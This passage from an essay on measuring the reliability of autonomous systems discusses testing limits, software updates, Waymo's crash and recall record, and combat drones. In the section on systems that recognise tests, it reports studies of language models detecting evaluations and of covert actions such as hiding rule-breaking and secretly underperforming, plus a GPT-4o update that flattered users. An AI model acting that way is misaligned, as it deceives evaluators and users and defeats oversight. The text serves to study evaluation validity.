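Designers of airliner controls aim for failure rates so low that no practical test can confirm them. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers a system allowed one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, or one in about ten billion hours. A tester running one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies the wait would still be 114 years, and one failure is far too few for a good estimate.

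Running the test faster than real time helps only if the system acts rarely. If a program receives one input a day and each input takes a tenth of a second to test, testers could get through the necessary inputs in 1.3 years. But flight-control software typically handles ten or more inputs a second, so testing at that speed saves no time. A faster simulator would save time, but the result would depend on the simulator's errors.

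In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculated what a failure-free record predicts. Someone who starts with no idea of a system's failure rate, and sees it run for *t* hours without failing, should put the chance of another *s* failure-free hours at about *t*/(*t* + *s*). After 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance of 1,000 more is therefore only about one half. A 99.9% chance of completing a ten-hour flight without failure requires a record of nearly 10,000 failure-free hours, and a one-in-a-billion chance of failing in the next hour requires about a billion. Littlewood and Strigini also examined models of a system's structure and arguments from good engineering practice, and found that these usually couldn't justify such high confidence either.

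A system can be extremely reliable without anyone being able to prove it in advance. Strigini (2025) notes that scheduled air transport is remarkably safe. He also recalls that when Airbus promoted its electronic flight controls in the 1980s by citing a one-in-a-billion probability of catastrophic failure per flight, Littlewood asked how the company had turned a requirement into a fact. Strigini thinks that writing out such an argument as formal probability often shows that nobody can support the original claim, and also shows what further evidence could prove a more modest one.

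Modest claims may be enough for much of what CCA do. An air force might accept losing one uncrewed jet in 1,000 flights, and 3,000 flights without a loss would support a claim that the jets meet that standard. It would presumably want a much lower rate of collisions with crewed fighters, and in trying to demonstrate that rate it would soon face the same difficulty as the airliner designers.

### Counting what is known before the test

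The failure-free rule treats a carefully designed car and a carelessly designed one alike, because it uses only the miles driven. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) let an assessor include a belief formed before road testing, based for example on simulation or checks of the car's backup systems. In their main example, the developer aims for a car with a death rate one hundredth that of human driving, and the assessor is 90% sure that the car already meets this goal.

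The assessor has not specified how bad the car might be in the remaining 10% of cases, and a convenient guess could make the result too optimistic. The method, called conservative Bayesian inference, therefore assumes whatever is least favourable to the claim. When the record is clean, the worst assumption is that the car is either exactly at its goal or only just worse than human drivers, because a much worse car would soon have failures on its record.

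A 90% belief means odds of 9 to 1, and the 95% target means odds of 19 to 1, so the clean miles have to multiply the odds by about 2.1. After *n* clean miles, the odds have grown by a factor of *e*^(*n*(*p* − *ε*)), where *p* is the human death rate and *ε* is the developer's goal. The same formula gives the table's middle row, for an assessor with no leaning either way.

| Belief that the car meets its goal | Starting odds | Growth needed | Clean miles needed |
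|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 2.1 times | 69 million |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 19 times | 273 million |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 171 times | 476 million |

Someone who starts at even odds therefore needs about as many miles under this method as RAND's 275 million, but the two results mean different things. The 95% in the failure-free rule means that a bad car would pass the test at most 5% of the time, while the 95% here is the probability that this car is at least as safe as human drivers, given the starting belief.

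The required mileage depends heavily on that belief. If the assessor starts out 80% confident instead of 90%, the requirement doubles to about 144 million miles, and at 95% the assessor needs no road miles. Someone who badly wants to put the car on sale can reach almost any answer by adjusting the starting figure, so the evidence behind it needs at least as much scrutiny as the driving record. No number of clean miles will support a claim better than the developer's goal, because the assessor never gave a reason to believe in anything better.

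According to Zhao and colleagues, the best source of a strong starting belief is a simple backup that doesn't rely on machine learning, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop. Engineers can verify such a system by established methods. In a CCA, the flight autonomy could partly fill this role. If engineers can prove that it rejects any command that would fly the jet into the ground, the air force has good reason, even before the first flight, to expect few such crashes. But that proof doesn't help the air force judge whether the mission autonomy will attack the right target.

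The evidence for the learned part is less mature. In *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020) propose building the starting belief from evidence gathered at each stage of a network's development. They divide the network's error into a part that no classifier could avoid, a part due to the choice of network design and a part due to imperfect training, and look for evidence that the last two are close to zero.

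*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to measure part of this. The researchers estimate how often a model misclassifies slightly altered inputs in each small region of possible inputs. They then weight those rates by how often each region comes up in use and add them to estimate the chance of an error on a random input. They tried the method on simulated underwater vehicles and a real ground vehicle. It requires knowing the operating conditions, and for an air force some of those depend on what an enemy does.

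### What one failure does

A single failure raises the failure-free requirement by more than half. The 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, so the 300,000 flight hours become 474,000 and the 275 million miles become 435 million. With a second failure, the 3 becomes about 6.3.

A failure is much more damaging when the case rests on a strong prior belief. Under the formula from Zhao and colleagues, one death in their 90% example raises the requirement from 69 million miles to nearly 1.6 billion. The assessor had said that the car was probably at its goal or better. On the least favourable reading, a good car is so safe that it would almost never kill anyone, so a death would be strong evidence that this car belongs to the bad 10%. If the assessor could justify the more specific belief that a good car is exactly at its goal, about 500 million miles would be enough.

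Zhao and colleagues calculated that, after an extremely long clean record, an unchanged car would have to drive about 9.2 billion further miles to compensate for one death. Developers will be tempted to put the failure down to bad luck and keep driving. They will also be tempted to decide afterwards that it shouldn't count, so testers need to define a failure before they start. Most developers would look for the cause and fix it, but the record then belongs to the faulty version, and they need some way of estimating how good the repaired one is.

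### Estimating reliability while it improves

Reliability growth models try to do this by fitting a curve to the failures seen during a programme of testing and repair. James Duane, an engineer at General Electric, noticed in the 1960s that the average failure rate of several kinds of equipment fell as a power of the total test time, much as labour hours fall on Wright's curve. If *N*(*t*) is the number of failures in the first *t* hours, Duane's model is

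*N*(*t*) = *K* × *t*^(1 − *α*)

where *K* sets the scale and *α* measures how fast the equipment improves. With *α* = 0 there is no growth at all.

Suppose a test programme for an uncrewed jet records 10 failures by 100 flight hours, 20 by 400 and 30 by 900. The number of failures grows with the square root of the hours, so *α* = 0.5 and *K* = 1. Over the whole programme, the jet has averaged one failure every 30 hours. But that average includes failures from early faults that engineers have since fixed. The current failure rate is the slope of the curve at 900 hours, which is (1 − *α*) times the average rate, or one failure every 60 hours.

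Larry Crow, a statistician working for the US Army, later turned Duane's curve into a statistical model in which failures occur at random at a steadily changing rate. With this model, analysts can put an interval around the estimate. With 30 failures, the 95% interval for *α* in this example runs from roughly 0.32 to 0.68. The interval doesn't include zero, so the improvement is probably real, but its pace is uncertain.

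Extending the curve shows how impractical it is to reach very low failure rates through testing and repair. If growth continued at the same pace, the jet would reach one failure per 1,000 hours after 250,000 hours of testing, and one per 100,000 hours after 2.5 billion. Confirming the lower rate in an unchanging version that already had it would take 300,000 failure-free hours, thousands of times fewer. Butler and Finelli found the same problem in a real experiment. Removing bugs from one program cut its failure probability from 98% per input to less than 0.1% by the sixth stage, and on the fitted curve each repair reduced the rate to about a quarter of its previous value. At that pace, 23 repairs would make the program as reliable as their hypothetical airliner system, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

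A growth model is also least informative about the latest version, which matters most. Zhao and colleagues stress that a downward trend in failures doesn't mean every update is an improvement. If the most recent repair to the jet had introduced a serious fault, the model would still estimate one failure every 60 hours until the fault caused a failure. Zhao and colleagues had earlier fitted such models to 51 months of Waymo's reports of human takeovers and found the models useful for predicting future takeovers. They recommend the models for planning tests, but not for deciding that a car is safe.

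### What disengagements measure

Counts of those takeovers, called disengagements, are the most widely reported figures on self-driving cars, because California requires companies testing on its public roads to report them. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, reanalysed 479 disengagements from December 2017 to November 2019. They estimated how much each company's rate of disengagements per mile changed from month to month. The intervals below are calculated from their estimates and standard errors.

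| Company | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement | Change in rate per month | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | about 12,000 | −2.1% | −5.1% to +1.0% |
| Cruise | 154 | about 8,300 | −7.0% | −9.1% to −4.7% |
| Pony AI | 43 | about 4,400 | −13.6% | −20% to −6% |
| Zoox | 58 | about 1,700 | +0.8% | −3.6% to +5.5% |

Cruise and Pony AI showed improvement. Falling 7% a month, Cruise's rate would have dropped by about four-fifths over the two years. Zoox's rate was flat, but the company had driven too little for that estimate to be reliable.

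Waymo's decline in disengagements looks weakly significant under the simplest model, which assumes that disengagements occur independently. But the monthly counts varied about twice as much as that model allows, perhaps because disengagements came in clusters or because the cars' routes changed. When Pan and colleagues widened the margin of error to match, they could no longer distinguish the decline from no change. They advise continued monitoring rather than a report of progress. Waymo may still have been improving, and it already had the lowest rate of the four.

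Even a real decline in driver interventions may have little to do with safety. Zhao and colleagues explain that some drivers step in needlessly, for instance when the ride is uncomfortable. At other times neither the car nor the driver notices a danger, and they avoid an accident only by luck. The number of interventions therefore depends on the driver as well as the car, and drivers may become less watchful as the car improves.

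Suppose an early version makes 100 dangerous errors per million miles, and the driver catches 90 of them. A later version makes 60, but the driver has relaxed and catches 30. Disengagements have fallen by two-thirds, while uncaught errors have risen from 10 to 30. Counting miles per disengagement, as the FAA slides recommend, would make this look like a large improvement.

Publishing the figure also gives companies a reason to reduce it by choosing easier roads or discouraging drivers from stepping in. Once a car runs without a human driver, there are no interventions to count, so the figure leaves out failures in which a driver might have stepped in. In October 2023, for example, a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco hit a woman whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over.

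### Waymo's crash record

Crashes are a better measure than disengagements, and Waymo's driverless cars have now covered enough miles to compare their crash rate with that of human drivers. This is the strongest public evidence that a long operating record can justify confidence in a learning system.

In 2025 Waymo's own researchers published a study in *Traffic Injury Prevention* comparing the company's cars with human drivers, based on 56.7 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. They counted the cars' crashes regardless of fault, and estimated how many human drivers would have had over the same distance on similar streets. Crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse were 85% less frequent, with a 95% interval from 39% to 99%. The interval is wide because such crashes are rare, but even a 39% reduction would be a large improvement. Waymo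 later extended the comparison on its website to 127 million miles, up to September 2025, and put the reduction at about 91%.

Insurance claims show a similar result. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re examined 25.3 million miles driven by Waymo's cars and found two claims for bodily injury, where about 26 would be expected from human drivers. Two claims instead of 26 is a reduction of about 92%. If the estimate of 26 is right and chance is the only source of error, the 95% interval for the reduction is roughly 72% to 99%.

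An obvious criticism of both studies is that Waymo helped write them. But outsiders can check Waymo's crash count, because companies have to report such crashes to the US road safety regulator, which publishes the reports. The figure for human drivers is easier to dispute. People often don't report minor crashes to the police, so researchers have to estimate how many are missing, and a high estimate makes Waymo look better. This matters less for crashes with serious injuries, which are harder to leave unreported.

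The results also depend on which human drivers Waymo is compared with. The average includes drunk drivers and old cars without automatic braking. The insurance study partly addressed this by also comparing Waymo with human drivers of recent car models only, and still found 90% fewer injury claims. Neither study shows how Waymo would compare with a sober, attentive driver in a new car, or how it would do in places with heavy snow.

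Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in self-driving safety, has often pointed out that whether the cars cause fewer deaths is still an open question. At the rate RAND used, human drivers would have had about 1.4 deaths in 127 million miles, so a fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would have a 25% chance of driving that far without any. It is reasonable to expect cars with far fewer serious injuries to have fewer deaths too, but that is an inference from one kind of crash to another, and a system could prevent most ordinary collisions and still have a rare fault that kills people.

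Waymo's record is so informative because its cars repeat roughly the same task in the same cities, serious crashes are common enough to count, and millions of human drivers provide a comparison. CCA have none of these advantages. Earlier versions of Waymo's software also drove most of the miles, so the record is stronger evidence about the company's development process than about the latest version.

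### Faults that every copy shares

Every aircraft running the same software version has the same "pilot", so an air force can add their flight hours together as evidence about it. But the total can mislead because identical copies tend to fail in the same circumstances. Suppose a type of jet loses an average of one aircraft per 100,000 flight hours, but always ten at once, when an unusual jamming signal reaches a whole formation. These events happen on average once per million flight hours. The fleet then has a 74% chance of flying 300,000 hours without a loss, compared with 5% if aircraft were lost one at a time. To rule out this loss rate at the 95% level, the air force would need three million hours without a loss, ten times as many as for single losses, because the losses come in groups of ten.

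Waymo's cars gave a harmless example on 20 December 2025, when a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco and many of the cars stopped in the road. Waymo explained that the cars had sent requests to its remote staff to confirm what to do at dark junctions, and the staff couldn't keep up with so many at once. A single car at a dark junction would probably have caused no trouble, so millions of miles of ordinary driving had revealed little about the problem.

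An excellent average record can also hide a fault that every copy of a system shares. In the autumn of 2025, Austin's school district counted about 20 times that Waymo cars had illegally passed stopped school buses, several after an update meant to prevent it. Waymo issued a software recall in December. Nobody was hurt, so the incidents did not appear in the injury figures, but every car with that software could have made the same mistake.

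Engineers often try to protect against faults by having several systems check one another. Butler and Finelli calculate that if three programs each fail on one input in a million, and a majority vote decides, a system receiving one input per second will fail about once in 100 million hours. This assumes that the programs fail independently. Without that assumption, the chance of failure in an hour could be anywhere from zero to about 1%.

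They describe an experiment that tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Programmers working separately wrote 27 versions of the same program, and the researchers ran all of them on a million inputs. Several versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, presumably because people find the same things difficult. Showing that such coincidences are rare enough is as hard as testing the whole system. If two programs failed together once in ten million hours, a tester who watched them for a century would probably never see it happen.

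Two copies of one model are even less independent than two programs by different teams. Pan and colleagues cite recent experiments in which AI agents built on the same model often failed together, and warn against multiplying the agents' failure rates to estimate how often they will all fail at once. If a target-recognition model is wrong once in 100 cases, a second copy with the same sensor data will usually be wrong in the same cases. Two CCA that identify the same vehicle as a tank may therefore give their pilot about as much evidence as one.

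## When the system, the setting or the opponent changes

Developers improve an AI system by replacing it with a new version, but an operating record covers only the version that was in use at the time. If CCA developers can deliver corrected software the morning after a flight, as Jensen hopes, pilots will always be flying beside a version with almost no record of its own.

A fleet of 500 jets might fly 50,000 hours a year. If the software stays the same all year and the fleet loses no jets, the failure-free rule supports a claim of fewer than one loss per 16,700 hours. If a new version arrives every month and no evidence carries over from earlier versions, each version flies about 4,200 hours, enough for a claim of fewer than one loss per 1,400 hours. With a new version every day, the claim weakens to fewer than one loss per 46 hours. More frequent updates leave less evidence about the current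 version's safety, even though they may be making the jets safer.

Pan and colleagues take the strict view that reliability evidence has to come from the exact configuration in use. They want engineers to document any change to a model, prompt, tool or workflow and retest whatever it affects. Some of the old evidence can still be valid after a change, but only if engineers know what the change affected.

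### What version A's miles are worth to version B

Zhao and colleagues calculated how much confidence carries over from one version of a self-driving car to the next. As in their earlier example, the assessor starts out 90% sure that version A meets its goal of one hundredth of the human death rate. After 69 million miles without a death, the assessor can be 95% sure that A is at least as safe as human drivers. The developer then replaces A with B. The only new belief the method needs is *φ*, the assessor's confidence that B is no worse than A.

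| Confidence that B is no worse | Chance that B is as safe as human drivers, before it drives a mile | Clean miles that B needs to reach 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | none |
| 99% | 94% | about 19 million |
| 80% | 74% | about 170 million |

The middle column follows from their formula. The method again assumes whatever is least favourable to the claim, which leaves three possibilities. Both versions may meet the goal, both may be just worse than human drivers, or A may be almost perfect while B is just worse than human drivers. If A and B drive *a* and *b* miles without a death, the odds that B is safe enough are

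(*φ* + *θ* − 1) × *e*^(−*ε*(*a* + *b*)) / [(1 − *θ*) × *e*^(−*p*(*a* + *b*)) + (1 − *φ*) × *e*^(−*pb*)]

where *θ* is the 90% belief in A, *p* is the human death rate and *ε* is the developer's goal. A's miles help to rule out the possibility that both versions are bad, because a bad A would probably have killed someone by now. But *a* doesn't appear in the last term, which covers a good A and a bad B. Only B's own miles can shrink it.

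At 80% confidence, B needs more than twice as many miles as A did, although the assessor has more evidence than before. Zhao and colleagues call this an apparent paradox. They explain that the assessor had direct grounds for believing that A met its goal, such as checks on its backup systems, but knows only that B is probably no worse than A. An assessor with equally good direct grounds for B could ignore A and ask for 69 million miles.

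A longer record for A hardly helps. At 80% confidence, the formula requires at least 160 million miles from B, however far A has driven. Beyond a few hundred million miles, more driving by A slightly raises the requirement, because the longer A goes without a death, the more likely it is that A was almost perfect, and that is the case in which the method allows B to be worse.

Raising *φ* from 80% to 99% would save B about 150 million miles, so developers have a strong reason to look for evidence that a new version is no worse than the old one.

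### Why a good trend isn't enough

The obvious evidence is the developer's record of past updates. Suppose the last 20 all made the car safer. If updates can be treated as trials under the failure-free rule, that record supports, with 95% confidence, only the claim that fewer than 14% of the developer's updates do harm. Lowering that figure to 1% would take about 300 good updates in a row. Someone would also have to show that each one made the car safer, which is nearly impossible when the failures are rare.

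Doubts about individual updates also add up. If each weekly update has a 99% chance of doing no harm, the chance that all 52 in a year do no harm is about 59%.

A trend would be stronger evidence if developers had good reason to think that their training method makes every update more reliable. Zhao and colleagues write that nobody has yet given such a reason and that doing so may be impossible, though limits on what training can change might help. They accept a forecast from past failures as a starting belief if the forecasting method's 99% claims have been right about 99% of the time. Researchers have rarely checked this at such high confidence levels.

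### Better on average, worse in places

An update can raise a system's average score and still break cases that used to work. If accuracy rises from 90% to 92%, the new version may have fixed 2% of cases and broken none, or fixed 9% and broken 7%.

Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2021), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, use the term "negative flips" for cases that an old model got right and its replacement gets wrong. When they replaced a small image classifier with a larger one, errors on a standard test fell from about 30% of images to about 25%. But roughly 4% of the images were negative flips, which made up about a sixth of the larger model's errors. One cause is that training usually starts from random parameters, so even two runs on the same data produce models with different errors. The researchers reduced the flips by giving extra weight in training to the cases that the old model had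 handled correctly.

When an update makes a system more accurate overall, the new errors it introduces can still outweigh the improvement for a person working with the system. In *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), Bansal, Nushi and colleagues had people repeatedly decide whether to accept a program's advice. The results taught them which cases the program tended to get wrong. An update then raised the program's accuracy from 80% to 85%. When the new errors fell in cases where people had learned to accept the advice, the person and the program together did worse than before. The researchers also retrained classifiers on real data about loans, reoffending and deaths in hospital. Ordinary retraining introduced many new errors, but adding a penalty for them made the updates more compatible with what users expected, often with little loss of accuracy.

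A pilot flying alongside a CCA could have the same trouble. Suppose he has learned that the CCA comes too close when he turns, so he leaves it more room in turns. A corrected version behaves well in turns but sometimes comes too close in descents, where he has never had to leave extra room. It could come too close half as often as the old version and still be more likely to hit him.

Developers of large language models run many tests before each release and still miss regressions. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and endorse bad ideas. The update had done well in automated tests, and users in a small trial had liked it. Some expert testers had said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released it anyway. Three days later OpenAI began to withdraw the update.

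A model's answers can also get worse without any change to its parameters. In August and September 2025, three faults in the software and settings that Anthropic used to run its Claude models degraded their answers. In the worst hour, one fault affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic's usual tests didn't detect the problems users reported, partly because the model often recovered from isolated mistakes.

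### Waymo's school buses

The school-bus failures that led to Waymo's recall in December 2025 were partly a regression. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, a long-standing feature that kept the cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles had not caused this problem until a release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus would sometimes calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on while the bus still had its stop arm out.

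The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, its engineers found the cause in October, and between 5 and 17 November they updated all 3,067 affected vehicles. No bus company could correct a habit in 3,000 human drivers so quickly. But the faulty release had also spread to most of the fleet before anyone noticed the problem.

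It's less clear that the repair worked. In Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo said it believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations. The school district in Austin, Texas, replied that five more violations had occurred after Waymo announced the update on 5 November. Those five are weak evidence that the repair failed, because some cars didn't have the new software until 17 November and the district had reported the violations by the 20th.

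Later violations are harder to explain away. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* describes a four-hour test in early December, for which the district lent Waymo seven buses and a car park. Two or three more violations followed. Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* lists violations on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, all well after every car had the update. These were less frequent than the 12 citations from 25 September to 14 November that Waymo linked to the fault. But the numbers are small, and the later period included school holidays, when there are few buses to pass.

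The January violation also had a different cause. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent Waymo's remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and an employee in Michigan answered "No". The car drove past the bus, as did five vehicles with human drivers.

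The November repair may therefore have fixed the fault it targeted, while cars kept passing stopped school buses for other reasons. Parents care about the total number of violations. To tell whether the repair worked, an engineer also needs to know the cause of each violation and how often cars encountered a stopped bus, but Austin's figures give only the violations.

A year later, on 9 November 2026, the regulator opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the repair was adequate, because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after the update. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) quotes Waymo as replying that it had received no citations since March. That is encouraging, though schools were closed for part of that time.

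An Austin police officer told Fox 7 Austin that about 98% of the drivers who received one of these citations that term did not receive a second, while Waymo had 24. He meant that people learn from a fine, which may be true, but one person might also encounter very few school buses in a term, whereas Waymo's cars were on the road all day. Counting each car as a driver would make the comparison fairer to Waymo than counting the software as one driver.

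### Whose hours are in the log

The employee in Michigan was part of the system that failed, although no software record would include him. CCA will also combine parts with separate histories, as the YFQ-44A did when it switched mission software in flight.

Suppose the flight lasted two hours and the change from Shield AI's software to Anduril's came after 75 minutes (both times are invented). The airframe and the flight autonomy would each have been in use for two hours, Shield AI's software for 75 minutes and Anduril's for 45. An entry of "two hours of autonomous flight" would be true of the aircraft but would overstate how long either company's software was in use.

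Some faults appear only when particular systems are combined. One company's mission software might command sharper turns than the other's, so that the flight autonomy, which keeps the jet within its limits, has to restrict them. The jet then turns wider than the mission software predicted. Neither part has failed by its own standard, and the fault would not appear in separate logs for each. Two aircraft and two mission systems make four combinations to record, and each record starts afresh in some respects when either company releases an update.

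The switch was also a single test of changing software in flight. With 95% confidence, one success shows only that such switches fail less than 95% of the time. If the Air Force plans to change software in flight during operations, it will need to log switches as well as flight hours.

### New places and new weather

The same version of a system can have a very different failure rate when its operating conditions change. Suppose a jet fails once in 10,000 flights in ordinary weather and once in 100 when ice forms on its wings. If 1% of its test flights meet ice, it will fail about once in 5,000 flights in testing. If it then flies somewhere with ice on 20% of flights, it will fail about once in 480.

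Testers can correct for this if they record results separately for each condition and know how common each will be. But even a long record can include very few trials in the conditions that matter. Of 3,000 flights without a failure, 30 would have met ice, which is only enough to show that the jet fails on fewer than about 10% of icy flights.

Zhao and colleagues also apply their two-version model to this problem, replacing the versions with two cities. If the assessor is only 80% sure that the second city is no more dangerous for the car than the first, the car must still drive about 170 million miles there after 69 million clean miles in the first.

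One of Waymo's other recalls in 2026 shows how changed conditions can reveal a fault. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), its cars could slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* reports that the recall covered 3,791 vehicles and followed an incident on 20 April in which an empty car met an impassable stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. The fleet had driven well over a hundred million miles by then, but few of those miles can have included deep water on a fast road.

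Waymo's first remedy was to change the operating conditions instead of the software's behaviour. It restricted driving in bad weather and updated the cars' maps while engineers worked on a permanent repair, according to a letter to the company from NHTSA (2026). Keeping a system within the conditions its old record covers is often the quickest way to make that record apply again.

Freeways were a bigger change. Most of the miles in Waymo's published crash record up to September 2025 were on city streets, and the company opened freeway rides to the public only that November. By July 2026 it was recalling cars that could drive at speed into freeway construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes this to software that sometimes failed to recognise the zone and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving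 cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that in November California barred Waymo from the state's freeways after a series of such incidents, and that the company stopped driving on freeways across the country. These incidents don't contradict Waymo's record on city streets, but that record was not evidence of how its cars would handle closed freeway lanes.

A system can sometimes detect that it has left familiar conditions. In *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020) studied an uncrewed aircraft that taxis using a camera. A neural network estimates from each image the aircraft's distance from the runway's centreline and the angle between its heading and the centreline. Ordinary control software uses these estimates to steer. The researchers built a statistical model that continually calculates the probability that the aircraft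 is within two metres of the centreline. They fitted it to simulated runs in clear and overcast weather between 7.30 am and 2 pm.

The model includes a monitor that flags images unlike those in the training data. When it flags one, the model stops using the image as evidence of where the aircraft is, so the calculated probability can fall and the aircraft can slow down or stop. This would keep an operator from relying on a daytime record at dusk. But the monitor can miss an image that looks ordinary and still causes the network to make an error. The results also came from a flight simulator, with the aircraft taxiing at constant speed.

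### Opponents who adapt

An enemy looks for a system's weaknesses, unlike the weather. A record of past fights covers only the situations that past opponents happened to create, and the next opponent can choose others. If an AI pilot loses in only one of every 1,000 kinds of situation, opponents who don't know which one will rarely win. An opponent who finds it can create it every time. An amateur used a weakness in this way to beat a top Go program in 14 of 15 games. If an enemy found one in an AI pilot, all the jets running that version would be vulnerable at the same time.

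An unchanged weapon can quickly become much less effective when the opponent adapts. The American Excalibur artillery shell steers by GPS. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a research organisation, testified to Congress in 2024 that the shell was about 70% effective at hitting targets when Ukraine first used it, and that Russian jamming had reduced this to 6% six weeks later. Even thousands of test firings without jamming would have predicted only the first figure.

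Frequent updates may also make the enemy's knowledge out of date, an advantage they don't have on public roads. How much they help depends on what changes. A change to the jet's radio behaviour might force the enemy to start again. But in the Go experiments, the retrained programs usually lost to new versions of the old trick.

Testers can make the search for weaknesses part of the test. An air force could give a skilled team full access to the software and a month to find a way to beat it, then record how long the team took. If ten such teams fail, that is better evidence of how the software would perform against a determined enemy than another 10,000 fights against the usual opponents, though an enemy with a better idea or more time might still beat it.

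### When a system recognises the test

A test can also mislead because the system behaves differently during tests, and the system needn't be intelligent to do this. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that detected the steering and speed patterns of an official emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The cars would have kept doing well on the laboratory test however many times it was repeated.

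In that case engineers had built the difference in, but large language models can learn to recognise tests through ordinary training, because test scenarios tend to be tidier and stranger than real work. Needham and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), showed models 1,000 conversations, some from tests and some from real use. Given one conversation of each kind, the best model would have identified the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing.

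Whether a model recognises a test matters if its behaviour depends on it. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, published a study of "covert actions", such as breaking a rule and hiding it or secretly doing badly on a task. They trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to avoid such actions and tested them in more than 180 settings. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini.

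But the models' written reasoning often included statements that the situation might be a test. Covert actions became more common when the researchers weakened this awareness and rarer when they strengthened it, so they couldn't rule out that recognition of the tests partly explained the improvement.

An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the situations it treats as real and in none that it treats as tests. At first it recognises 20% of tests, so testers see misbehaviour in 8% of them. After further training, it recognises 90% of tests but otherwise behaves the same. Testers now see misbehaviour in only 1% of tests, while the rate in real use is still 10%.

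Newer models have made the measurement harder. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, wrote in about 13% of its automated test conversations that it might be in a test. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's internal patterns associated with recognising tests, it misbehaved somewhat more often, though mostly no more than earlier models. Apollo tested an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release in February 2026 and found so many such remarks that it didn't think it could learn much about the model's behaviour in real use without substantial further experiments.

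The figures count only recognition that the model puts into words, so they may be too low. They also don't show that recognition always changes behaviour, and a model that treats everything as a possible test might behave well everywhere. The problem is probably smaller for an air-combat agent that receives only positions and speeds than for a software agent that reads its instructions. But the air-combat agent may learn to depend on features that only exercises have, such as a minimum altitude or an opponent who never flies out of the area. Testers can reduce both problems by making tests resemble real use, or by making unannounced checks of the system's behaviour during real use.

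### How part of a record carries over

Engineers who update software every week do not gather all their evidence again after each change. Other industries make formal arguments that evidence about an old product can support a new one. Zhao and colleagues note that American regulators can accept a new medical device as "substantially equivalent" to an existing one, and that European railways have a similar standard. Developers of AI systems mainly use regression tests, comparisons of the old and new versions' decisions, and staged release as evidence.

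A regression test library contains cases that earlier versions handled correctly and failures that engineers have since fixed. If a new version passes 10,000 cases drawn from real flights, the failure-free rule supports the claim that it fails on fewer than about 0.03% of such cases. The claim doesn't cover situations missing from the library. Waymo can now add every recorded encounter with a school bus to its library, but before September 2025 it had less reason to suspect that changing how its cars predicted traffic would affect how they responded to school buses.

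Developers can find some unexpected effects of a change by running the new version silently alongside the old one and comparing their decisions. If the two agree in 99.9% of situations, much of the old record still applies there, and testers can concentrate on the other 0.1%. The comparison becomes less useful after a disagreement, because the new version would have acted differently and met situations that the old one never did.

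In a staged release, a few vehicles get the new version first, and the rest wait. This limits the damage from common faults, but the early group may be too small to reveal rare ones. Waymo linked 12 citations to the school-bus fault over about 50 days in a fleet of 3,067, or roughly one per 12,800 vehicle-days. At that rate, a trial group of 150 cars would have driven for about 85 days, on average, before the first citation. Placing the group in Austin, where every school bus has cameras, would have shortened the wait, but Waymo would have had no reason to choose Austin for its cameras unless it already suspected a problem with school buses.

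When part of a CCA changes, the record of the unchanged part is the most likely to still apply. A new mission system can use the same flight autonomy as the last one, and years of flying may have shown that the flight autonomy keeps the jet within its limits. But even this record only partly carries over because, as Zhao and colleagues point out, a backup's chance of success depends on which problems the learned software passes to it. A flight autonomy that has stopped every dangerous command from one mission system has a record of handling that system's mistakes, and the next system may make different ones.

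## How operators' confidence changes with repeated use

Engineers can compare two versions of a program on thousands of stored cases. A pilot flying beside a collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) judges it mainly by what he has seen it do, and his confidence changes as he watches, whether or not the software has changed.

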